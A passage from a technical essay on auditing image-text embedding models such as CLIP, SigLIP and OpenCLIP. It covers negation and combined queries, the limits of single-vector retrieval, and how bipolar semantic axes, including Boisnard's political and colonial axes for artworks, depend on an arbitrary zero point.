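The effect can undo the reversal in the table. Suppose every item's score for "woman" were 0.10 higher, as might happen with a different wording. The man's photograph would then score 0.34 and 0.26, and the woman's 0.24 and 0.34. The man's photograph would again rank above the woman's by both the minimum (0.26 against 0.24) and the product. The order by sum would not change, because every item's sum would rise by 0.10.

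Rank fusion avoids the problem by discarding the scores and keeping only each item's position in each list. The common version, reciprocal rank fusion, gives an item the score

$$\sum_i\frac{1}{k+r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the item's rank in list $i$ and $k$ is a constant, often 60, which keeps a single first place from dominating. In an illustrative collection, the man's photograph ranks 1st for "surgeon" and 400th for "woman", which gives 1/61 + 1/460 ≈ 0.0186. The woman's photograph ranks 30th and 40th, which gives 1/90 + 1/100 ≈ 0.0211, so it comes first.

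Rank fusion makes an item's score depend on the rest of the corpus. If the museum bought 200 portraits of women that matched "woman" better than either photograph but matched "surgeon" poorly, the two photographs would drop to 600th and 240th place in the "woman" list. Their fused scores would become about 0.0179 and 0.0144, putting the man ahead even though the model and the two pictures hadn't changed. Auditors who want to draw conclusions about the model should therefore be wary of rank fusion. A milder correction is to subtract each query's average score over the corpus and divide by the spread of its scores. This still depends on the corpus, but it preserves the relative sizes of the differences between items. Corrected scores can be combined by taking their minimum but not their product, because some are negative.

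### Orthogonal negation

The previous section left open how much of an unwanted concept to subtract in vector arithmetic. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) derives the amount from the vectors themselves. Its example is a person interested in spiders who searches for "web NOT internet". Most search systems of the time searched for "web" and then removed documents containing the word "internet". Widdows instead removed the meaning of "internet" from the query before searching, using an operation from quantum logic.

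The idea is that two vectors at a right angle are irrelevant to each other. So the new query should be at a right angle to $b$, the unwanted concept. Write it as $q=a-w\,b$ and require that $q\cdot b=0$. This gives $a\cdot b-w\,(b\cdot b)=0$, and therefore

$$q=a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

For vectors of length 1, $b\cdot b$ equals 1, so orthogonal negation subtracts $b$ from $a$ with weight $a\cdot b$, the cosine between the two queries. The weight is zero if the concepts are unrelated, which leaves the query unchanged, and it grows as the concepts overlap more.

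In the fruit-bowl example, the surgeon ranks first as long as the weight is below two thirds. If "surgeon" and "man" have a cosine of 0.5, orthogonal negation gives the right order. If they have a cosine of 0.8, the surgeon scores 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.076 and the fruit bowl scores 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10, so the fruit bowl ranks first again. This is a risk in models where even unrelated phrases have a high cosine. One remedy is to average the embeddings of many varied phrases and subtract that average from both vectors before negating. This removes some of what all phrases have in common, so the angle between the vectors depends more on what is specific to the two phrases.

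Orthogonal negation removes the direction $b$ from the query, but it does not remove every item that falls under $b$ from the results. Take $b$ = (1, 0, 0) and $a$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The formula gives $q$ = (0, 0.8, 0). An item at $a$ has a cosine of 0.8 with this query, and an item at (0, 0.7, 0.71) has a cosine of about 0.7. The first item ranks higher, even though its cosine with the unwanted concept is 0.6 and the second item's is zero, because the score does not include how well an item matches $b$. A search for "surgeon NOT man" may therefore return plenty of men, and a user who wants none of them has to set a maximum score for "man" as well.

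This indifference can be useful in an audit. Someone checking whom a model shows as surgeons wants to keep the word "surgeon" from favouring men, without excluding them. Removing the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" suits this aim better than removing the vector for "man", which also stands for "person". If there are several unwanted directions, the software must make them orthogonal to one another before removing them. Otherwise, removing the second can put some of the first back into the query.

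### Leaving the logic to the phrase

Combining scores or vectors cannot specify how two concepts relate. A photograph of a male surgeon with a female patient matches both "surgeon" and "woman", so it satisfies any version of AND. To search for a surgeon who is a woman, the auditor has to write the query as a phrase and rely on the encoder to interpret its grammar correctly.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. Its four tasks test whether a model can match attributes to the right objects, get relations the right way round, and recognise the correct order of the words in a caption. For example, a model that understands relations should distinguish "a surgeon examining a nurse" from "a nurse examining a surgeon". Several models scored at or below chance, as if they treated captions as unordered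 bags of words. This is unsurprising given how CLIP is trained. A training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the words alone are usually enough to pick the right caption.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. Its retrieval task uses ordinary captions extended with a true statement about something missing, such as "There is no dog in the image", and then rephrased by a language model. OpenAI's CLIP had the right COCO photograph among its first five results for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the extended ones. The extended captions still described what was in the photograph, so a model that ignored the added statement would have scored the same on both. CLIP did worse on the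 extended captions, presumably because mentioning a dog pulled the query towards dogs.

The benchmark's multiple-choice task is harder to pass by accident. The model must match an image to one of four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny, so guessing would score 25%. The best CLIP-type model scored 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negative. The 3% is far below chance because the wrong answers included sentences like "This image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. CLIP matched the word "dog" and ignored the "not", an error Alhamoud and colleagues call affirmation bias.

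A model with 632 million parameters did no better than one with 86 million, and using the two newer encoders, SigLIP and Apple's AIMV2, did not help either. ConCLIP's makers trained it specifically on negation, but it placed negated captions for different objects at nearly the same point, so it could tell "no dog" from "dog" but not from "no cat".

Further training on captions with negation helps somewhat. Alhamoud and colleagues report that it raised CLIP's result on the extended captions from 48.0% to 57.8%. However, the same amount of training on ordinary captions raised it to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the negated captions. The gap between results on the original and extended captions is more informative, and it was 6.8 points for the original CLIP, 4.3 after ordinary training and 0.7 after training with negation. In the multiple-choice task, CLIP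 reached only 54.4%, even after training on both negated captions and multiple-choice questions.

Text-only encoders have the same weakness. *LogiCoL* (2025) compared questions such as "films set in Libya and Tunisia" with "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". No film can answer both, yet the similarity scores for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.88. In the first test by Faltings and colleagues, queries with three negations scored 0.52, which is worse than random order. They found little difference between the encoders they tried, including NV-Embed, which is built from a large language model. Models that answer questions about pictures in words also struggle with negation. Zhang, Su and colleagues tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions in *NegVQA* (2025), and the largest models did better than the medium-sized ones. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes negation as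 unresolved, even for models trained with it in mind.

Vexler, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *NSFL*, combine the written phrase with the separate scores. One image in their paper scored 0.35 for "dog", 0.27 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.26 for "dog but not giraffe", so the score barely registered the negation. But the first two numbers are informative. Adding "giraffe" lowered the score by 0.08, which suggests that there is no giraffe. For the same image, "dog and man" scored 0.44, so adding "man" raised it by 0.09. The basic rule for two concepts counts this change twice:

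$$s=s_{AB}+\bigl(s_{AB}-\max(s_A,s_B)\bigr)$$

where $s_{AB}$ is the score for the whole phrase. This gives 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19 for "dog and giraffe" and 0.44 + 0.09 = 0.53 for "dog and man", so the gap between the two doubles. NOT has a separate rule, which never relies on the encoder's reading of the word "not". On a test of negated text queries, where a model earns a point only if it gets both halves of a pair right, the method raised accuracy from 0.256, about the level of guessing, to 0.508. That is a large gain, though still a coin flip per pair.

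An auditor should assume that an untested encoder ignores "not". If "a surgeon who is not a man" returns the same pictures as "a surgeon who is a man", the auditor learns a lot about how the encoder handles negation but nothing about how it associates surgery with gender.

### How many different lists one vector can return

Even an encoder with perfect grammar would have to express each query as one point. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many different result lists a single vector can produce. Take $n$ items and suppose that, for every possible set of $k$ items, some query puts exactly that set on top. The lowest score in the set must beat the highest score outside it by at least $2\gamma$, so that small errors do no harm. All vectors have length 1. Then the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

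$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. The proof is short. Two different sets need two different queries, and the required gap in scores forces these queries to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every query without any two balls overlapping. All of the balls fit inside one large ball of radius $1+\gamma$, whose volume is $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ times that of a small one. There cannot be more sets than small balls that fit.

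With a gap of 0.2, returning every possible set of 10 items from a million takes at least 52 dimensions, every set of 100 takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. EmbeddingGemma 2 has 768 dimensions, so the bound is no obstacle for the short lists that an auditor reads by eye. It does rule out returning every possible set of 1,000, but nobody needs this in practice, because most sets of 1,000 pictures have nothing in common that a query could name.

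To see what this means for real models, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short texts, each listing things a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?". Each query has exactly two right answers. These all come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. The table shows the share of right answers that appear in the first 100 results for the full collection, and in the first two results for a small version with only those 46 people.

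| Model | 50,000 texts, first 100 | 46 texts, first 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embed | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

These results are very poor for such a simple task. Keyword search does well because the query contains the exact word used in the text. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms, the keyword search score fell by almost 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that read all 46 texts and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

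Their own experiments give reason to doubt that the dimension is to blame. When they skipped the encoder and let an optimiser place the query and item vectors freely, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of 46 items. Qwen3 Embed has 4,096 dimensions, with which they extrapolate that the optimiser could handle all pairs of about 250 million items. If no gap between scores is required, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for a collection of any size, although the scores would then differ by too little to be usable.

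Two later papers support the doubt. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that for all sets of $k$ out of $n$ items, the best achievable gap requires only a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$. Because of the logarithm, a collection can grow a thousandfold with only a moderate increase in dimensions. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, took the stored embeddings of real models and, for each query in 20 datasets, searched directly for the vector that would best retrieve the right documents. These vectors retrieved over 95% of the right documents in nearly every dataset, while the vectors from the models' own encoders rarely retrieved more than half, and often less than a quarter.

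So the stored items are usually arranged well enough, but the encoder fails to turn the query's words into the right point. Training on examples did not fix this: after fine-tuning on LIMIT, a Qwen3 model answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right answers to new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task that a small network could solve perfectly but a broad class of learning methods could not learn in any reasonable time. It is unknown whether ordinary language is hard in the same way.

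If a search for a combination fails, the items' embeddings may therefore still contain the distinction. An auditor can look for it with a classifier trained on example pictures, much as the relevance-feedback systems in the previous section do. Finding a vector that separates the examples proves very little, however, because in several hundred dimensions some vector will separate almost any small set of pictures from the rest, whether or not they share a concept. The result is evidence of a shared concept only if the classifier also succeeds on pictures that weren't used to train it.

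### Several vectors per item

The alternative with the best results so far is to give up on the single vector. Multi-vector models keep one vector for each token of a text or each part of an image. To score an item, the software takes each query vector, finds the item vector that matches it best, and averages these best matches:

$$S(Q,P)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\ \max_{p\in P}\ q\cdot p$$

Here $Q$ is the query's set of vectors and $P$ is the item's. The maximum acts as an OR over the parts of the item, and the average acts as a soft AND over the parts of the query. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT, a model of this kind, on LIMIT, and it found 99.8% of the right answers to new queries.

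Several vectors might do better than one only because they contain more numbers. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work left open whether a single vector with equally many numbers could do as well. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, settle this for one family of queries, which join several conditions with AND and allow several alternatives within each. For $m$ conditions, a single vector needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with $m$, while a set of vectors needs a total size proportional to $m^6$, which is far smaller when $m$ is large.

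They also turned these queries into a shopping test with 50,000 products. A query might ask for something in black or brown, in denim or satin, and for the office or the beach, with seven to nine such conditions in all. The cleanest comparison uses Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either one vector or many from the same network. After they fine-tuned both outputs together, the multi-vector output found about twice as many of the right products in its first two results as the single-vector output. *NeoMME* (2026) points out that mathematical constructions and synthetic tests on text don't show that several vectors are better for every task, or that the same would hold for pictures. Using several vectors also takes more storage, because the amount needed grows with the number of tokens.

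Each part of the query has its own best match, so "surgeon" can match one person in a photograph and "woman" another. A photograph of a male surgeon with a female patient therefore scores well, even if the auditor is looking for female surgeons.

### Composing an image with a text

Some queries are easier to show than to describe, so in composed image retrieval the user supplies a reference picture and a text describing what should be different. *A Comprehensive Survey on Composed Image Retrieval* (2025) dates the task to 2019 and gives the example of a dress picture with the request "I want the dress to be black and more professional". The colour and style should change, and everything else should stay the same.

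Adding the two vectors is a crude way to do this, since addition doesn't take into account which features of the picture the text is meant to replace. A learned composer is a function trained to combine the picture and the text into one query vector, which the software compares with the stored images as usual. The training data are triplets of a reference picture, a text and a target picture, and training moves the composer's output towards the embedding of the target. People usually write the texts, but software picks the pairs of pictures by simple rules.

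Other composers work without such triplets. *InfoCIR* (2026) describes textual inversion, which converts the reference picture into a vector that the text encoder can process like a word. The system can then insert this made-up word into a sentence such as "a photo of [the word] in black". Still other methods use a large language model and need no additional training.

With a composer, an auditor could search using a photograph of a male surgeon and the text "the same, but a woman", then check whether the search returns a female surgeon or a nurse. If it returned a nurse, the association could come from the composer's training pictures as easily as from the encoder. The picture may also have had little influence on the result. *A Sketch+Text Composed Image Retrieval Dataset for Thangka* (2026) criticises CIRR, a widely used dataset for this task, because its reference and target pictures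 are often so different that the search depends mostly on the text. The auditor should therefore also search with the text alone and with the picture alone. If the text alone returns nurses, the photograph of the surgeon did not cause the result.

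## Scoring items between two concepts

Readers of a ranked list usually look only at the first few results, but some questions concern the whole collection. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model places a museum's portraits of women nearer to "passive" and its portraits of men nearer to "active". To find out, the auditor scores every portrait against both concepts and compares the two groups' scores.

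A scatter plot shows each item as a point, with its score for one concept on each axis. A bipolar axis subtracts one score from the other, giving each item a single number between two opposed poles. That number is easier to report but also easier to misread, because its sign seems to assign the item to one pole or the other.

### One concept on each axis

Impett and Offert built a free tool for each of their two experiments with CLIP. CLIP-MAP colours a city map by how well street photographs match a phrase, and 2D-CLIP draws a scatter plot for two phrases. 2D-CLIP runs in the browser, so it also works with a private collection stored on the user's computer.

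On the map of Paris, the centre best matched "A photo of Paris", but other phrases make the map more informative. The parts that looked most like Los Angeles were at the edge of the city. One of the most "dystopian" parts also looked the most like New York. The most "dystopian" of the 10,000 pictures showed the inside of a laser tag hall on the outskirts. Anyone who saw only the map might take that spot for a finding about the suburb, so the highest-scoring pictures are worth opening.

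For the scatter plot, Impett and Offert scored 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago against "naked" and "nude". Most European languages have one word for both, but art historians have long distinguished the two concepts. Kenneth Clark associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a balanced, confident body. John Berger argued that a naked body becomes a nude when somebody looks at it as an object.

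The images lay close to a rising diagonal, because a picture that matches one word well usually matches the other too. The small deviations from it are more interesting. Jules Joseph Lefebvre's *Odalisque*, a reclining woman, was on the "nude" side, as were many other unclothed women lying or sitting. Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)* was on the "naked" side with classical sculptures of men, including a bronze Hercules after Lysippos, whom Clark credited with some of the finest nudes in art. Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso scored highest for both words.

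Impett and Offert conclude that CLIP's concept of the nude depends on both gender and medium. The two are hard to separate in this collection because unclothed men appear mainly in sculpture. A statue of Aphrodite in their sample also scored as more naked than nude. If sculptures of women generally score this way, medium may explain much of the apparent effect of gender.

The example illustrates Impett and Offert's main argument, that a plot of this kind reveals something about both the model and the collection. A picture's position depends on what CLIP learned about the two words, but the overall pattern also depends on which depictions of bodies the museum acquired and in which materials. They argue that anyone who uses such a model to study images must also study the model, and they do not treat this mix of influences as a fault to correct. Plotting a second collection that includes many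 painted male nudes would help separate the two influences.

### Both concepts on one axis

Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the two poles and $x$ that of an item, all of length 1. The item's score on the bipolar axis from $a$ to $b$ is

$$s(x)=x\cdot(b-a)=\cos(b,x)-\cos(a,x)$$

This score uses the same subtraction as a search for one concept without another, but both ends of the ranking matter. On a scatter plot with equal scales, the score corresponds to an item's distance from the line where both cosines are equal, and it discards the item's position along that line. For example, a painting with a cosine of 0.27 for "naked" and 0.29 for "nude" would score 0.02. A landscape with cosines of 0.12 and 0.14 would also score 0.02, although it has nothing to do with either word. Publishing both cosines solves this problem, as it does for a summed query.

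Some researchers divide the score by the length of $b-a$, which gives the cosine between the item and the axis. This changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the items. The length of the axis is $\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)}$, so it is 1 if the two poles have a cosine of 0.5 and 0.4 if they have a cosine of 0.92. An undivided score cannot exceed this length, so if a model places the two pole phrases close together, every item will get a small undivided score.

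### What human ratings have confirmed

Rating things between two opposites is older than embeddings. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to place words on scales, for instance by judging whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or to "rough". Three underlying factors explained much of the variation in their answers: good or bad, powerful or weak, and lively or sluggish.

Researchers can also compute such a scale from embeddings, without a survey. In *SemAxis*, An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) average the vectors of several words for each pole, subtract one average from the other, and score a word by its cosine similarity to the resulting axis. They collected pairs of opposites from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts, asked online workers to confirm that the words were opposites, and removed near-duplicates. This left 732 axes, most of them almost at right angles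 to one another.

Only one axis, from negative to positive sentiment, was checked against human judgement. It had ten hand-picked words at each pole. For a random positive word and a random negative word from a standard list, the axis gave the positive word the higher score 92.2% of the time. It also put roughly 74% of word pairs in the same order as people's ratings did.

With one word at each pole, the result depended heavily on which words were chosen. "Good" and "bad" scored 92.4%, "happy" and "evil" scored 67.2%, and 100 such pairs averaged 78.2%. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each pole word raised the average to 80.6%, still far below the hand-picked lists. Poles built from the most extreme words in two existing sentiment dictionaries scored 77.8% and 67.5%. The suitability of the words therefore seems to matter more than their number.

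Kozlowski and colleagues (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, tested axes for gender, race and class. Their gender axis averages the differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", and the other two are built the same way. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including foods, sports, occupations and first names, on scales from 0 to 100, such as how feminine or masculine a steak is. The table shows how closely the average ratings correlated with the scores from four sets of word vectors, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

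| Source of the training text | Gender | Race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Books scanned by Google | 0.78 | 0.17 |

For class, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.60. Axes built from six to ten word pairs matched the survey better than axes built from any single pair. Agreement was highest where people's associations were strong. With the Google News vectors, the race axis ordered first names the same way as the survey in 100% of the pairs that respondents clearly told apart. For clothing, where respondents saw little difference, the figure was 51.8%, about the level of guessing. In related work, the 2018 paper *Semantic Projection* aims to recover what people know about several distinct features of an object from word embeddings.

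A high correlation with ratings shows that an axis captures people's associations, which may differ from the facts. Techno owes much to African American artists in Detroit, but the survey and the word vectors both placed it towards the white end of the race axis.

Two axes can also overlap. Kozlowski and colleagues found that in American books from the early twentieth century, the direction towards femininity partly coincided with the direction towards high social class. By the century's last decades, the two axes were almost at a right angle. When axes overlap, a high score on one may partly reflect the other, so the results should include the angle between them.

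None of these tests checked whether a score of zero is neutral. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the order of the words or their correlation with the ratings. An and colleagues sorted words into positive, neutral and negative, but they chose the cut-offs to match the known share of each class in the test data. Kozlowski and colleagues interpret a score near zero as no association. For example, they describe soccer as having no strong link to either gender. Their survey supports the order of the sports, but it cannot show that a score near zero means no association.

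### Three models and 301 artworks

The zero point matters a great deal in *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (Boisnard, 2026), the most detailed use of bipolar axes on art considered here. Ethology is the study of animal behaviour, and Boisnard proposes to study models in the same way, by observing what they do with the same material. The corpus contains 301 artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century, including African masks alongside Western paintings, photographs and neon works. One chart gives the number as 303, which fits the published percentages better.

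Boisnard compared OpenAI's CLIP with two other models. OpenCLIP has the same design but was trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions gathered from the web with little filtering. SigLIP was trained on WebLI, a collection that Google has not released. The main test used the phrases "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged" as poles. Boisnard then added five axes with several terms at each pole. One axis had terms such as "aesthetic" and "timeless" at one pole and terms such as "colonialism" and "exoticism" at the other. The table gives the share of artworks that each model placed on the side of the pole named in the first column.

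| Pole | SigLIP | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politically engaged | 59.4% | 33.3% | 4% |
| Colonial | 9.2% | 69.6% | 81.8% |
| Subversive, rather than canonical | 85.8% | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Human body, rather than building or landscape | 6.9% | 59.7% | 52.1% |

The models also differed in which works scored at the extremes. African masks had the two highest political scores in SigLIP, but OpenAI's CLIP placed them on the apolitical side. Boisnard suggests that captions for African art in SigLIP's training data often mention colonialism, resistance or identity, while captions for Western art describe style and technique. If so, SigLIP would have learned the stereotype that non-Western art is inherently political and Western art is neutral.

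Boisnard generalizes from such results using two terms. "Computational latent politicization" is the way political categories can form in a latent space without anyone intending it. "Emergent bias" is bias that can't be measured against a correct answer, because nobody can say, for example, how political a Vermeer is. According to Boisnard, only a comparison between models can expose it. Boisnard also borrows Michel Foucault's idea of an archive that shapes what people can say, and treats training data as a kind of archive that shapes which associations become prominent.

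Boisnard also labels each model's way of seeing. OpenCLIP is "entropic" because it picked up accidental political associations from the web. OpenAI's CLIP is "institutional" because its political works come mainly from avant-garde movements that museums and critics discuss in political terms. SigLIP is "semiotic" because it appears to apply the vocabulary of contemporary criticism consistently.

Even scores for brightness seemed to depend on the model. On an axis from "deep shadow underexposed darkness" to "bright overexposed highlight luminosity", OpenAI's CLIP put 97.7% of the artworks on the bright side and SigLIP put 77.2% there. Four of the ten works that OpenAI's CLIP ranked brightest were neon pieces by Joseph Kosuth, photographed against a black background. Boisnard infers that the model responds more to the concept of neon light than to the brightness of the pixels. Six of the ten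 works that OpenCLIP ranked darkest were by Ludwig Meidner, who is known for apocalyptic scenes. Boisnard takes this as a sign that the model confuses gloomy mood with physical darkness. SigLIP ranked paintings by Rembrandt, La Tour and Vermeer among the darkest, so Boisnard considers it more sensitive to actual light.

### Why zero need not be neutral

The percentages all depend on treating zero as the border between the poles. To see what sets this border, let $m$ be the average of all the item embeddings in the corpus. Since $x=m+(x-m)$, each score splits into two parts:

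$$s(x)=\underbrace{m\cdot(b-a)}_{\text{the same for every item}}+\underbrace{(x-m)\cdot(b-a)}_{\text{averages to zero over the corpus}}$$

The left-hand part is an offset that shifts all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Only the right-hand part varies between items. An item scores zero when its deviation from the average cancels the offset, and there is no reason such an item should be neutral.

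A small offset can change the shares greatly. Suppose the scores in a corpus follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. An offset of +0.02 then puts 84% of the items on the side of pole $b$, while an offset of −0.02 puts only 16% there. Two models could therefore rank every item identically and still give these two percentages.

The offset depends on the collection through $m$ and on the wording through $a$ and $b$, and the encoder affects all three. The formula gives an exact form to Impett and Offert's point about studying the model and the collection together. CLIP also places images and texts in separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap, so a phrase can be closer to images in general for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Training does not guarantee that two arbitrary phrases will be equally close to the average picture. This is especially unlikely for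 phrases such as "apolitical neutral", which hardly anyone would write as a caption.

Boisnard describes no step that removes this offset. For OpenAI's CLIP, the paper gives the raw numbers for 15 African masks, and each score is one cosine minus the other. One mask has a cosine of 0.1365 with "political engaged" and 0.1392 with "apolitical neutral", so its score is −0.0027. The scores for the other two models presumably come from the same software. If so, all the shares in the table include an offset of unknown size.

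Some of the results suggest that the offsets are large. OpenCLIP's extreme scores on the political axis are −0.146 and +0.019, so their midpoint is far below zero. On the brightness axis, the extremes for OpenAI's CLIP are −0.018 and +0.129, and 97.7% of the artworks fall on the overexposed side. Hardly anyone would call that many of them overexposed, so zero is more likely in the wrong place. A misplaced zero probably also explains why SigLIP put only 6.9% of the works on the side of the human body, since the corpus is full of portraits and nudes.

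If the scores are roughly normal, each share determines the offset needed to explain it, in standard deviations. On the political axis, an average score 1.75 standard deviations below zero would produce OpenCLIP's 4%, and one 0.24 standard deviations above zero would produce SigLIP's 59.4%. Boisnard reports a standard deviation of 0.047 for OpenCLIP's scores on the colonial axis, so an average score of about 0.043 would put 81.8% of the works on the colonial side, even if the model had no particular tendency to link art with colonialism.

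The offset is part of the model's behaviour, and all three models scored the same works against the same phrases, so the different shares show a real difference between the models. But that difference may not be about politics or art. SigLIP may place "political engaged" relatively close to pictures of any kind, just as one version of it matched even photographs of cars to "men" more often than to "women". A quick way to test this would be to score a few thousand photographs of kitchens and trees on the political axis.

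The shares also lead Boisnard to explanations that are hard, though not impossible, to reconcile. Boisnard attributes the masks' political scores to captions about colonialism and resistance in SigLIP's training data, but takes the model's low colonial share as a sign that the same data contain little postcolonial criticism. Boisnard then treats the high share at the subversive pole as evidence that SigLIP has learned the critical vocabulary of art history. Separate offsets on the three axes would produce the same shares even if none of these explanations were true.

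### What the rankings still show

An offset cannot change the order of the artworks, so it cannot explain differences in order between models, such as the one for the African masks. In SigLIP, masks ranked first, second, fourth and ninth for political engagement. In OpenAI's CLIP, all 15 masks scored below zero while a third of the corpus scored above it, so none of the masks was in the top third.

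The explanation for the difference is less certain. SigLIP's ten most engaged works also include cubist pictures by Picasso and a futurist painting by Luigi Russolo, which share angular, simplified forms with many African masks. The model may be responding to those forms rather than to African origin. Adding European carnival masks and African textiles to the corpus could test this. If the carnival masks ranked as high as the African ones and the textiles did not, the finding would be about masks rather than Africa.

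The rankings also show agreement among the models that is not visible in the shares. All three models rank works by Russolo among the ten most engaged. Photographs by Larry Clark and paintings by Ernst Ludwig Kirchner are in the top ten of both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, although these models classified 33.3% and 4% of the corpus as engaged, respectively. A rank correlation over the whole corpus would measure the models' disagreement better than the gap between the shares does.

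One of the sharper differences between the models is in their scores for Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* on an axis from order and harmony to domination and power. All three models put a similar share of the works on the side of order, roughly 70% to 77%, so differing shares do not complicate this comparison. SigLIP gave the painting +0.026, which places it among the minority on the side of domination. OpenAI's CLIP gave it −0.066 and OpenCLIP −0.083. Boisnard suggests that SigLIP has learned critical readings of the bourgeois home as a place of unequal power between men and women. The models do rank the painting differently, but a single painting is weak evidence for such a specific explanation. Scores for other Dutch interiors, with and without a man in the room, would be more informative.

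For brightness, the neon works remain good evidence that OpenAI's CLIP responds to the idea of light. The contrast with SigLIP is weaker than it looks, because SigLIP's two darkest works appear to be two files of the same Rembrandt self-portrait, and Rembrandt's dark *Anatomy Lesson* ranks as its third brightest. Meidner's pictures are also the two darkest in OpenAI's CLIP, so this pattern is not specific to OpenCLIP. Brightness is easy to compute from the pixels, as Boisnard notes, so one could correlate each model's ranking with the measured values instead of judging by a few famous artists.

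On the body axis, SigLIP ranked conventional nudes highest, while Francis Bacon's distorted figures took four of OpenCLIP's top ten places. This is evidence that the models differ in which bodies they represent as typical. A work outside SigLIP's top ten could still rank well above the landscapes, so these rankings do not establish Boisnard's claim that distorted bodies are invisible to SigLIP. For the colonial axis, Boisnard's text gives shares and spreads but discusses no individual works, so little of that finding can be relied on without corrected scores.

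Comparing the spread of scores between models is also risky. A wide spread only means that a model gives different artworks very different scores, and those differences may be accurate. The spread also depends on how close together the model places the two pole phrases. The average standard deviation across the axes was 0.014 for SigLIP, 0.024 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.044 for OpenCLIP. Boisnard concludes that SigLIP is the most coherent of the three and OpenCLIP the most unstable, and this is part of the basis for calling them "semiotic" and "entropic". But the spread doesn't measure stability, which one would test by changing the wording or cropping the images and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

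### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to subtract the corpus's average score from every score, which removes the offset and makes zero the score of an average item. This makes it fair to compare items within the collection and to compare their relative positions across models, but the scores no longer show whether the collection as a whole leans towards one concept. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, about half of the works will fall on each side of zero, whether the museum collects protest posters or flower paintings.

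To find out whether a collection as a whole leans towards one pole, one needs a reference corpus from elsewhere. With $r$ as the average embedding of the reference items, the corrected score is

$$s_r(x)=(x-r)\cdot(b-a)$$

If a museum's works average 0.03 on the political axis and a broad sample of art averages 0.025, the museum's lean is the difference, 0.005. If another model gives averages of −0.05 and −0.055, the lean is the same, although nearly all of that model's raw scores may be negative.

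The reference items should resemble the collection in everything except the concept under study. If the collection consists of paintings and the reference items are photographs, the corrected score will include the effect of the medium. In the Chicago sample, this effect was strong enough to put a photograph at the top for both "naked" and "nude". No reference corpus is completely neutral, so researchers should always name the one they used.

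A scatter plot allows a similar check without calculation. If a model generally favours one phrase, the whole cloud of points lies to one side of the line of equal scores. Viewers can then judge each item by its distance from the middle of the cloud. The plot also shows when scores for one phrase vary much more than scores for the other, which subtracting an average would not correct.

Human ratings can give a score of zero a meaning that averages cannot. Several people could label a sample of the artworks as politically engaged or not, and the auditor could set the cut-off where the scores best agree with the labels, then test it on other works. Scores can be compared with people's judgments even though, as Boisnard rightly says, there is no correct answer for a Vermeer. Kozlowski and colleagues had no correct answer for the masculinity of a steak either, and compared their axes with average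 opinion. For style, art history offers defined opposites, such as Heinrich Wölfflin's "linear" and "painterly". *WP-CLIP* (2025) describes a version of CLIP that predicts Wölfflin's principles, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from Google, falls short at the same task.

The wording of the poles needs as much care as the zero point. "Apolitical" contains the word "political", and CLIP-type encoders handle negation poorly, so they may place the two poles closer together than their meanings justify. "Engaged" is a natural term for committed art in French, but in English captions it may more often refer to couples. Boisnard acknowledges that other terms would probably give other results and takes this as further support for the claim that meaning in these spaces is unstable. This sensitivity to wording also complicates comparisons between models. If a new phrase can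 move SigLIP's result as far as switching to OpenCLIP does, a difference found with only one wording cannot be attributed to the models.

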